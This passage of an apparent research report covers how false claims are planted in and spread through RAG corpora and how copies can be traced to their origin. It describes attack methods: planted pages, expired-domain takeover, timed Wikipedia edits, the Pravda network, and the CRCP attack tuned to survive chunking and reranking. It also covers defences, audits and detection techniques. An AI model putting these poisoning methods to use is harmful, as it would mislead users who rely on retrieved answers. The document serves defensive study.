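The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of them planted. With the weights, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and rose for two questions, even though all the planted documents had low-reliability labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the penalty by giving a planted document a false label. A planted document would also avoid it if a trusted source republished the text,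 because the document would then carry that source's genuine label.

Fixed weights also ignore differences between sources of the same type. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate a weight for each source from how often it agrees with the others. The system answers a set of test questions from each source separately and takes a majority vote on each question. A source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winning answer, not counting questions it could not answer. With N sources, its voting weight becomes

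v = N × w − 1.

The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle, and later uses them to choose between conflicting answers to users' questions.

Suppose four sources have the following invented reliabilities: a stock exchange (0.9), a trade newsletter (0.6), the aggregator (0.5) and the forum (0.4). Their voting weights are 2.6, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The exchange's notices show that the manufacturer is still trading, but the other three sources repeat the bankruptcy claim, so "bankrupt" wins by 3.0 to 2.6. If those three counted as one source with the newsletter's weight, the highest of the three, "trading" would win by 2.6 to 1.4. Copying can also distort the weights, because sources that repeat one another's mistakes agree more often and so appear more reliable.

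*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions among the retrieved documents. A language model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents.

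Shen and colleagues prove that this works when planted documents are a small minority. If the second model made no mistakes, the method would remove every planted document as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were planted. To allow for some mistakes, they assume that at most a fifth are planted, and show that the risk of keeping any planted document then shrinks rapidly as the number of retrieved documents grows.

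They consider it realistic to assume that only a small minority of the retrieved pages are bad, because search engines have spent decades making it difficult to push many bad pages to the top of the results. But reputable sites can help an attacker by repeating the claim. If three of five retrieved documents reported the bankruptcy, they would form the largest consistent set, and the system would discard the annual report and the stock exchange notice. To count the three as one source, the system would need evidence that they were copies, which their provenance records do not contain.

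## How does planted text reach a corpus through other publishers?

The false claim about the pump manufacturer reached the corpus through a forum and a news aggregator. In documented cases, false text has also spread through scientific papers, Wikipedia and sites that copy news automatically.

Planted text can reach an answer through live web search, a stored corpus, or the model's training data. A system with live search looks for pages when the user asks a question, so a planted page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it. A system with a stored corpus uses pages that its crawler collected earlier. Text in training data can affect answers without being retrieved, so the operator has no retrieved passage to find. The best-documented cases involve live search, while the evidence on stored corpora comes mainly from experiments.

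### Planted pages, forums and papers

The shortest route is to publish the text on one's own website, without a republisher. In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain created a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described Germain as a talented hot dog eater. The trick takes about 20 minutes. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* adds that the experiment also targeted the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. The page had hardly any competition because almost nobody searches for this subject.

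*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes other researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites they did not own and that AI search tools often cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week. Their attempts with other topics mostly failed, perhaps because those topics already had reliable pages.

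A forum can make one person's invention look like common knowledge. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Antipov's *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (2026) describes what appears to be the same hoax, in which participants combined invented posts with faked screenshots and an imitation website. A search tool could therefore find the story in more than one place.

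Scientific papers can also pass on a false claim. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* explains that in 2024 scientists posted findings about "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly linked to computer use. They had invented the disease, the authors and the funder, which they called the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots began to describe the disease as real. It is unclear whether the chatbots found the posts by searching or had learned of them in training.

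According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India then cited the invented findings as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal later retracted their paper. Until then, a crawler could have collected the claim from a respectable publisher that had no part in the hoax.

### Expired domains and timed edits

An attacker can also take over a web address that a dataset's compilers already trust. Kapelinski and Kreutz summarise a study by Carlini and colleagues of two public image datasets that researchers use as training data. The datasets list the web addresses from which users must download the images, and some of the domains had expired. For US$60, an attacker could have registered enough of them to control 0.01% of each dataset.

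Poisoning a text corpus may take an even smaller share than 0.01%. PoisonedRAG's smallest corpus has about 2.7 million texts, so 0.01% would be about 270 texts, and the attack needed only five per question.

A RAG operator who repeatedly crawls a fixed list of trusted sites could face the same problem if one of those sites' domains expired. The provenance record would contain the correct address, but it would have a new owner. An investigator would have to compare the crawl date with the date the domain changed hands.

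Carlini and colleagues also showed that an attacker can edit a Wikipedia page shortly before someone takes a snapshot of the site for a dataset. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but the snapshot still contains it. The study was about training data, but stored RAG corpora often come from Wikipedia snapshots too, as did two of the corpora used to test PoisonedRAG. Once the edit is undone, an investigator who looked only at the current page would find nothing wrong, but Wikipedia's public edit history normally shows the change, its time and the account that made it.

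### The Pravda network

The best-studied republisher of propaganda is a group of websites known as the Pravda network, after the Russian word for "truth". VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites in three groups:

- 147 sites, the oldest from 2013, are named after places in Russia and Ukraine.
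- 41 sites from 2022 are aimed mainly at Russian speakers in Ukraine.
- Five sites from 2023 publish in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

The sites produce no original articles. Their software copies text from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and the websites of local authorities. The five newest sites also use machine translation, which occasionally makes mistakes. In one article copied from TASS, the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, became "The Column". Those five sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023, or about 1,700 a day.

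Few people visited the five sites, which averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The French site did not appear among Google's first results for general searches such as "France Ukraine", but it ranked first for the unusual search "leader palestine syndicate". This ranking could matter more for AI search than the site's small readership, because a chatbot may search for such specific phrases.

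The French site names its source at the bottom of each article, so VIGINUM could trace some texts back to where the site got them. On 23 December 2023, a Wikipedia editor added two of the site's articles as references to a new French page about a naval operation in the Red Sea. Both articles had come from pro-Russian Telegram channels. Readers who checked only the Wikipedia references would have seen what looked like a French news site.

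One video of supposed French "patriots" who supported Vladimir Putin reached the Pravda network through YouTube and then Telegram. A YouTube channel posted it in August 2023, on the day the channel was created, and fewer than 800 people watched it. Several Telegram channels reposted the video, the Pravda network's French site copied one of those posts, and automated accounts on X later shared links to the network's articles. VIGINUM noticed similarities to an earlier Russian intelligence operation that staged demonstrations in European cities, but it did not establish who made this video.

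The network has since grown much larger. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that its pages often appear as sources on Wikipedia, in the notes that X users add to misleading posts, and in chatbot answers. ISD, which researches disinformation, found 919 outside websites that linked to the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD suggests that the writers came across the articles while looking for sources on subjects of interest to Russia.

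### Linking the sites to a company

VIGINUM first had to show that the sites belonged together. The five newest shared an address on a server in Russia, page code and a layout. They also used the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, as the 41 sites aimed at Ukraine. To confirm where the French site was hosted, VIGINUM went through a range of 255 neighbouring Internet addresses, requesting the site from each until one returned it. It then used the addresses to find the 147 other sites.

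The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) uses archived web pages to link the network to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea. Archived versions of the oldest sites had TigerWeb's logo at the bottom of the page, next to the Russian words for "development and technical support". Even older copies gave an email address belonging to the company's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb's own website also had a page whose address contained the name of one of the network's sites. The logo and the email address have since disappeared from the live sites, so VIGINUM could not have found them without the archive.

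DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) confirmed the link and added another clue, a review that one of the network's portals had left on a Russian site that rates web companies. In the review, the portal said it had ordered a Crimean news aggregator from TigerWeb.

That review suggests that TigerWeb had a client. VIGINUM also thinks this is possible but could not identify one. It found similarities with Inforos, a network that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but not enough to prove a direct connection.

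The European Union nevertheless imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025 for running the network. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the sites still republish material from sanctioned Russian outlets and Telegram channels.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez report that the chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025).

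In the audit, whose full text the AI Incident Database reproduces, NewsGuard asked each chatbot about each of 15 false claims in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated the claim. Only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, and some of those rejected the claim.

At least 95 answers therefore repeated a claim without linking to the network. Some came from two chatbots that do not cite sources. The others may have come from another publisher, training data or the wording of the question. The audit did not separate these possibilities, so its headline figure does not measure how often the Pravda network caused a false answer.

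Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* a month later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% referred to the Pravda network. Most of those references came with some sign that the claim was doubtful, and only four answers used the network's pages as support.

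Differences in method explain part of the gap. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim with no more than a warning to be cautious, and it designed a third of its prompts to elicit a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set. Their own study was small, and they call it preliminary.

The two teams also explain the results differently. NewsGuard describes "LLM grooming", a deliberate attempt to fill training data and search results with propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues point to data voids, subjects on which there are few reliable sources. Nearly all of the 34 references to the network in their study came in answers to very specific questions that closely matched its articles. The researchers would have expected references in answers to general questions too if the network had influenced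 the models more broadly.

This is good evidence that the network's pages appear mainly when there is little else to find. It does not rule out deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can create such a data void by inventing an event that no reliable publisher has reason to cover. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.

Studies from 2026 support the idea that the choice of question matters. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on work by the British think tank Demos about claims from one EU-sanctioned Russian organisation. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro, in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

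| Study | Models | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demos | 5 | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI | 2 | 256 | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, 71% for Mistral Large |
| Greene and Shapiro | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10%, even on Kremlin narratives |

GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim but questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. The shares of all answers are still well above Greene and Shapiro's figures. The pump manufacturer would probably resemble GDI's subjects more than Greene and Shapiro's, because newspapers seldom report that a small company is not bankrupt.

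### Why blocking the sites may not be enough

An operator could exclude known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the Pravda network's domains from its model's training data. For live search, GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 and 13 of 34).

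The test was too small to show that blocking has no effect, but its result is what one would expect if the same claims were available from other publishers. Sadeghi and Blachez similarly note in their audit that the network keeps adding domains and that its articles come from other sites that a chatbot could find directly.

*SWARM* (2026) collects search results for 20 recurring Russian propaganda narratives, gathered in nine languages with both slanted and neutral searches. Only about 15% of its 2,183 pages came from blocklisted domains. Some of the other pages may reject the propaganda, so an operator would have to read them to find out which ones repeat it.

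### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, a source ends up citing a copy of its own claim. Suppose the aggregator reports on Monday that the pump manufacturer is bankrupt and cites the forum. On Tuesday, a trade newsletter repeats the story and cites the aggregator. On Wednesday, the aggregator replaces its link to the forum with a link to the newsletter.

The article now has a more respectable source, but nobody has checked the claim. An investigator who follows the links will go from the aggregator to the newsletter and back. The links will not lead to the forum post unless someone kept Monday's version, and the investigator will need other evidence to work out which copy came first.

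A RAG system can end up citing its own answer through another publisher. If the newsletter's editor asks the system about the manufacturer and publishes its answer, a crawler may add the newsletter to the system's corpus, and the next answer can then cite the newsletter as a source. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes an actual "AI-fueled feedback loop" that involved a real company's fictional website and unreliable answers from Google.

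Ordinary syndication, in which many outlets carry one agency's report, can be just as misleading without any circle. GDI asked both models whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral stated the capture as fact in some of its eight answers. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and noted that every report it had found, from both Sputnik and TASS, came from that ministry. Claude could see this because the reports named their source. Otherwise, the two agencies might have looked like independent sources.

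### What survives splitting and reranking

A copied claim has to get through the system's processing before it can affect an answer. Many systems split pages into passages and use a reranker, a second model that reads each retrieved passage together with the question and keeps the most relevant ones. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that most earlier tests of poisoning left out these steps.

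They tested three existing attacks and their own new attack, CRCP, on stored corpora with three question collections and six language models. The table shows the range of success rates.

| Attack | Retrieval only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Splitting can separate the words that get a text retrieved from the false statement. To measure the damage, Nie and colleagues divide the similarity score of the best passage by the score of the whole document:

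retention = highest score of any passage / score of the whole document.

With passages of 128 characters, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP. A passage generally needed about 0.70 to get past the reranker.

CRCP starts with text written by GPT-4o and replaces words to raise its scores with both the retriever and the reranker. It also tries different passage boundaries so that each passage still contains the subject and the false answer. The attacker needs similar open-source models to practise on, or at least a way to obtain the reranker's scores. When Nie and colleagues optimised the text for retrieval alone, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 14%.

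These results probably exaggerate the effect of splitting in ordinary systems. The longest passages in the test had 512 characters, whereas a common limit of 512 tokens allows roughly 2,000 characters of English. PoisonedRAG's short texts would normally fit into one such passage. The reranker could still reject them, because it gives higher scores to passages that read coherently and answer the question.

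None of the planted texts in this experiment passed through another publisher. A forum user who rewrote a planted text could remove the words the attacker had chosen to raise its scores. The rewriting could also help the attacker, because a short news item that names the manufacturer and reports its bankruptcy is already the kind of self-contained passage that rerankers score highly.

### How far anyone has followed the path

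None of these incidents has a complete trace from a false RAG answer back through several republishers to the first publication. VIGINUM's two paths include several steps, but they end at Wikipedia and X, with no evidence that a RAG system retrieved the text from there. The chatbot audits start from the answer and show which pages it cited, but not how the claim reached those pages.

In the planted-page tests, the experimenters knew where the text came from because they had planted it. Germain's page had no republisher to trace. The invented disease reached a journal, but it is unclear whether any chatbot took the claim from there.

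Outside researchers also cannot see everything a chatbot retrieves. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to infer some sources from the wording of the answers. A chatbot's operator could instead log the retrieved pages.

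## Can copies of a text be traced back to the first publication?

A provenance record that names the aggregator gives the operator only the immediate source of the bankruptcy claim. To trace the claim further back, the operator has to find other pages with the same text and work out which appeared first. Software finds copies fairly well if they keep the wording, but working out their order depends mostly on dates and other evidence from outside the text.

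### Measuring how much two texts share

RAGtrap's hash lookup fails if a single character changes. Near-duplicate detection tolerates some editing because it compares many small pieces of each text, usually shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few consecutive words. "The manufacturer filed for bankruptcy" contains three three-word shingles: "the manufacturer filed", "manufacturer filed for" and "filed for bankruptcy". A 100-word passage contains 98 three-word shingles.

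The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two texts together. If A and B are the two sets of shingles,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a republisher changes one word in the middle of a passage, the three shingles that contain it change. Ten changes, spaced so that no shingle contains two of them, alter 30 shingles and leave 68 unchanged. Each version then has 30 shingles that the other lacks, so the two versions contain 128 different shingles, and their similarity is 68/128 = 0.53. The table assumes that no shingle occurs twice in the passage.

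| Words changed | Shingles still shared | Different shingles in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89 | 107 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 68 | 128 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 23 | 173 | 0.13 |

A collection of a million passages has about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare in full. MinHash instead compares small signatures of the texts. Each of many hash functions gives every shingle a seemingly random number, and the signature keeps the lowest number in the text for each function. For any one function, each distinct shingle in a pair of texts is equally likely to have the lowest number. The two texts have the same lowest number only if that shingle appears in both texts, which has probability J. The fraction of matching numbers in the two signatures therefore estimates the similarity.

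*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, uses 64 hash functions. At a similarity of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06. To avoid comparing all the signatures, the software divides the 64 numbers into 16 groups of four and considers only pairs of texts that agree on a whole group. A pair passes this stage with probability

1 − (1 − J⁴)¹⁶.

By this formula, the copy with ten changes would pass about three times in four, and the copy with 25 changes about once in 200. The software then calculates the exact similarity of the pairs that pass and accepts those at 0.80 or above. It would accept the copy with three changes, but not one with four, which would have a similarity of 0.78.

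The final check removes false matches but cannot recover pairs that the first stage missed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team et al., 2026) therefore calls the same technique a practical but imperfect control.

### Reprints and rewrites

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets for near-duplicates, using five-word shingles and a threshold of 0.6. It found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection.

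They then classified 150 of the matching pairs, with an AI assistant drafting the labels and two of the researchers checking some of them.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets carried a news agency's story | 52 |
| One company owned both outlets | 40 |
| Both licensed other shared material | 22 |
| Both reproduced a press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
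| False match caused by standard text, such as a login page | 27 |

In most of these pairs, both outlets had received the text from somewhere else rather than one copying the other, so an investigator who found only the two articles would still be missing the original.

Metales and colleagues also made two kinds of copy from 200 articles. For one kind, they removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text, much as a newspaper might shorten an agency report. The software matched 92% of these to their originals. For the other, three language models reworded the articles but kept every fact, name and number. The software matched none of the 600 rewrites. Their median similarity was between 0.04 and 0.06, well below that of the passage with 25 changed words.

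Other methods found many of the rewrites. Embeddings, the kind of vectors a RAG retriever uses, compare meaning instead of exact wording. TF-IDF compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. The researchers also measured how many names, dates and numbers the texts had in common. The table shows what share of one model's rewrites each method caught while wrongly flagging 5% of a comparison set. For the last column, the model also invented a few details to make its rewrites look like original reporting.

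| Method | Plain rewrites found | Rewrites with invented details found |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word shingles | 6% | 11% |
| TF-IDF | 64% | 55% |
| Five embedding models | 46–75% | 42–63% |
| Names, dates and numbers | 91% | 78% |

Embeddings did worse than names and numbers because two reporters who cover the same event independently also write texts with similar meanings. A rewrite usually keeps the original's names and numbers, while a second reporter tends to add new ones.

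Journalists who rewrite an agency story or press release often add names and figures too. Metales and colleagues tested a version of their method that flags a text if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations are new. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports, but recognised only 11 of 63 pairs that came from the same source. In the pump manufacturer's case, it could easily miss the trade newsletter if the editor had added a comment from a supplier. Shingles separated these human-written pairs from independent reports better than names and numbers did, because some journalists keep long passages unchanged.

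Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, ask whether having a possible source makes a text easier to predict. They calculate the probability that a language model gives to text P with and without source S in front of it. The gain is

D(P ← S) = log p(P | S) − log p(P).

A large gain means S contains information that helps the model predict P, even if the wording has changed. In a test with 200 scientific texts and 86,822 possible sources, reordering the results of an ordinary search by this score placed an average of 90% of a text's true sources in the first ten results, compared with 84% for the best embedding method.

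News again caused difficulties. Using the average gain, the system identified copying in 63% of pairs of articles about the same event. A version calibrated for such pairs reduced this to about 0.1%. The researchers counted all of these as errors, although they did not know whether any of the articles had copied from another. They also caution that a gain does not prove that one text came from the other, because a shared subject or style can also produce a gain.

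An investigator can also search for the claim itself. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a competition to match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers had already checked, including claims in other languages. The same approach could find a German forum post about the pump manufacturer's bankruptcy, but would not show whether its author had read the English post.

### Similarity has no direction

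Jaccard similarity is the same whichever text comes first, so finding a group of similar texts doesn't reveal who copied whom. Metales and colleagues give the example of two articles that each summarise a press release and a third that copies one of them. The software puts all three in one group, although only the third copied another article.

Guo and colleagues' gain differs between the two directions, but the difference may not show which text appeared first. A long article may help a model predict a short summary better than the summary helps it predict the article, even if the article is an expanded version of the summary.

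The style of a text can sometimes show whether it is a rewrite. Chong and Specia (2012), in *Linguistic and Statistical Traits Characterising Plagiarism*, tested whether software could tell an original passage from a paraphrase of it. The software identified the original correctly for 74% of paraphrases written by people and 95% of those made by automatically shuffling and replacing words. Guessing would have been right half the time.

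The originals came from books in Project Gutenberg, an online library. Some of the most useful measurements were of how closely a passage resembled other originals from the same collection, so the software may have partly learned to recognise old books. The test was also done long before language models could paraphrase fluently. The result is therefore weak support for using style to tell which modern web pages came first.

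### What dates can establish

Dates can rule out many supposed copies. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,037 articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages and found 8,432 pairs of similar sentences. In more than half of these pairs, the Slovenian article existed before the agency received the foreign one, which left 4,004 possible cases of reuse.

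For each Slovenian sentence, the researchers then kept only the earliest matching foreign article, which they assumed was the most likely origin. This left 1,087 pairs. The assumption is reasonable for choosing among the 15 agencies, but the earliest agency may have taken the sentence from a source outside the collection. Some sentences also matched because journalists used standard phrases for similar events.

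*Sampling the News Producers* (2018) also used publication times to infer the direction of copying between news sites. In one month, True Pundit copied 60 articles from The Daily Caller. However, most of the highly similar articles had the same author on both sites. In those cases, the publication times show which site published first, but nobody had copied another writer's work.

These studies had usable publication times. On the open web, a publisher can put any date on a page, so someone who plants a false claim today can make it look two years old. An archive's date is better evidence because an outside organisation records when it saved the page. If the saved copy contains the claim, the claim existed by that date, though it may have appeared much earlier.

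The difference matters when an archive visits some sites more often than others. These invented dates show how the order can be reversed.

| Page | Published | First archived |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 27 July | 19 August |
| Forum post | 30 July | 9 August |
| Aggregator's article | 3 August | 3 August |

An investigator who relied on the archive dates would conclude that the claim began with the aggregator. Earlier copies of the thread can narrow the range of dates when the post could have appeared. If the archive had also saved the forum thread on 28 July, and that copy did not contain the post, the investigator would know that the post appeared between 28 July and 9 August.

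SalahEldeen and Nelson (2013), in *Carbon Dating The Web*, described a program that estimates when a page first appeared using web archives, the first time someone shared or shortened the link, Google's last visit, and the modification date reported by the page's server. They tested it on 1,200 pages whose creation dates they had verified by hand. It produced a date for 76% of the pages, and 33% had the correct date. Removing the archives or the server's date worsened its results the most.

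Archives may be getting less complete. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that major publishers, including The New York Times and The Guardian, have also started to block the archive because they fear that AI companies will train on its copies. If a newspaper that blocks the archive repeats the bankruptcy claim and later deletes the article, investigators may find no trace of it. The owner of a planted page can also block archives.

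The search is especially misleading when the original has been deleted. If the planted page disappears before anyone archives it, the search returns the forum post as the earliest version, and the dates don't show that an earlier one is missing.

### Links and copied mistakes

A link to an earlier page can lead an investigator to a source that no text comparison would find. But *NewsDeps* (2019) notes that news articles do not contain citations and rarely refer readers to other articles. A publisher can also change a link later, as in the example of circular reporting, or link to a respectable source instead of the one it used.

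Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared facts, because two writers may independently report the same fact but are unlikely to make the same strange error. For example, if another French site had called the foreign minister "The Column", it would probably have copied the Pravda network's faulty translation rather than the original TASS report. Scholars have long used shared errors to work out how hand-copied manuscripts are related.

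Mistakes can also suggest the order in which copies were written. In this invented example, the planted page gives an impossible date for the bankruptcy filing, and later writers add their own errors.

| Mistake | Planted page | Forum | Aggregator | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing dated 31 June | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director's name misspelled | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Debt in dollars instead of euros | No | No | Yes | No |

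All four texts share the impossible date, so they are probably related. The newsletter lacks the forum's misspelling, which suggests that its editor used the planted page or a copy that is now missing. The other three are consistent with copying from the planted page to the forum and then to the aggregator, with one mistake added each time.

They would also fit a path in the opposite direction, if the forum user had corrected the currency and the planted page's author had then corrected the name. An investigator has to judge which direction is more plausible. A language model makes this harder if it corrects the mistakes while rewriting the text.

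### Finding a source from the pattern of spread

Sometimes investigators know which sites published a claim but have no reliable publication dates. In *Rumors in a Network*, Shah and Zaman (2009) asked how often investigators could still identify the source using only the connections between the sites.

In their model, a rumour starts with one person in a network and spreads along its connections. The time it takes to cross each connection is random and independent of the others, with the same average everywhere. Anyone who has heard the rumour keeps it and can pass it on. The investigator knows who has heard the rumour and how they are connected, but not when each person heard it.

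Suppose five sites have the bankruptcy claim. Site A is connected to B and C, and B is also connected to D and E. If C was the source, the claim had to reach A, then B, and then D and E in either order, so it could have spread in only two orders. If B was the source, the claim could have spread in twelve different orders.

Shah and Zaman call this number of possible orders the rumour centrality of a site. For a network without loops, they calculate it as

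R(v) = N! / (T₁ × T₂ × … × T_N),

where N is the number of sites with the rumour, and T counts the sites in the branch that starts at each site and leads away from v. If A is the source, the branch from A contains all five sites, the branch from B contains three, and the others contain one each. This gives 5!/(5 × 3) = 8.

If every site in the wider network has the same number of connections, all possible orders are equally likely. The rumour centralities then give the probability that each site was the source, assuming all sites were equally likely at the outset.

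| Possible source | Possible orders | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 43% |
| A | 8 | 29% |
| D | 3 | 11% |
| E | 3 | 11% |
| C | 2 | 7% |

B is the best guess, but it is more likely to be wrong than right. Guessing does not necessarily get easier as the rumour reaches more sites. If the sites form a line, the best guess is always the one in the middle. Counting the orders in which the rumour could have reached the sites shows that this guess is correct about 8% of the time with 101 sites and 2.5% with 1,001. The chance tends to zero as the rumour spreads, because the two ends advance at random and the source is rarely exactly halfway between them.

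A branching network preserves more information. If every site has three connections, the chance of naming the true source tends to 1/4 as the rumour spreads. The method succeeds if none of the three branches leading away from the source contains more than half of the sites that have the rumour. In a very large spread, the three branches' shares are equally likely to be any three numbers that add up to one. Each branch has a 1/4 chance of exceeding one-half, and no two can do so at once, so the chance that one of them does is 3/4, leaving a 1/4 chance of success.

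Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, derived the limit for any number of connections d from three upwards:

α = d × I(1/(d − 2), (d − 1)/(d − 2)) − (d − 1).

Here I is the incomplete beta function evaluated at one-half. For d = 3, I equals 3/4, which again gives α = 1/4. The chance is about 27% with four connections and approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, as the number of connections grows.

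When the method names the wrong site, it tends to name one that had the rumour soon after the source. With three connections per site, the formula for later sites gives an 89% chance that the method will name one of the first five sites to have the rumour. Finding an early copy could still help an investigator, because it may contain a link or a mistake that leads to the source.

The results also depend on the shape of the network. Shah and Zaman prove that the chance of success tends to 100% in some branching networks that grow more slowly with distance from the source. In simulations on maps of the Internet and the US power grid, the method usually found the source or came within a few steps of it.

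The model does not use timestamps, although complete and accurate ones would identify the source immediately. It assumes that nobody deletes a copy, that the investigator can find every copy, and that the connections are known. On the web, a newsletter's editor may take a story from a site that the newsletter has never linked to. The model also assumes a single source and does not use the texts themselves, so it cannot use copied mistakes as evidence. *Schemes of Propagation Models and Source Estimators for Rumor Source Detection* (2021) reviews later methods that allow for several sources or for a list of suspects.

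### Marks added before publication

All the evidence so far is left by accident. Someone can also mark a text in advance so that copies are easier to recognise.

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in word choice. The company that runs a language model can add one while the model writes. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible words into two halves at each step, and the model picks from one half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half.

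In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 words would come from the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the model chose 140 words from that half, the count would be more than five standard deviations above the average, which is strong evidence of a watermark. If someone then rewrote the text and only a quarter of the original choices survived, the expected count would fall to 110, which could easily occur by chance. At that survival rate, a rewritten text would need about 1,600 words to reach four standard deviations above the average, far more than most RAG passages contain.

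A watermark can show which company's model wrote a text, but not who asked for it unless the company gives each user a different key. It does not help if the attacker writes by hand or uses a model without a watermark. If a republisher rewrites the planted text with a watermarked model, the new watermark identifies the model the republisher used.

A canary phrase is a distinctive phrase or invented detail that an author adds to a text to find copies later. The fictitious secretary in Stoll's fake files served a similar purpose. An author can also give each recipient a different canary to find out which of them passed on the text.

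A random string of letters survives direct copying, but a person or language model rewriting the passage will probably drop it. An invented name is more likely to survive, since rewrites often keep names. The author has to add either kind of canary before publication, and someone who plants a false claim has no reason to do so.

The RAG operator could use one to test a suspected route. If the operator posted a harmless made-up product name on the forum and the aggregator published it a day later, this would show that the aggregator copies from the forum. It would not prove that the bankruptcy claim took the same route.

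### The same claim without the same text

If two pages contain the same unusual paragraph, one almost certainly depends on the other or both depend on a third. Pages that only make the same claim may have no common source. For example, a competitor might invent a story that a pump manufacturer is bankrupt, and a customer could independently make the same claim after confusing the company with another of a similar name. The claim would then have two origins, and the earlier page might have nothing to do with the passage in the corpus.

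The more specific a false claim is, the less likely it is that two writers made it up independently. The scientists who invented bixonimania also invented its name, so anyone who mentions the disease must have got it from them, directly or through others. The false statement "The manufacturer is bankrupt" contains no such clue, but a version saying that it filed for bankruptcy on 31 June with debts of €4,317,250 contains two, the nonexistent date and the exact sum. In a true report, an exact date and sum would be much weaker evidence of copying, because independent reporters could have found both in the same court file.

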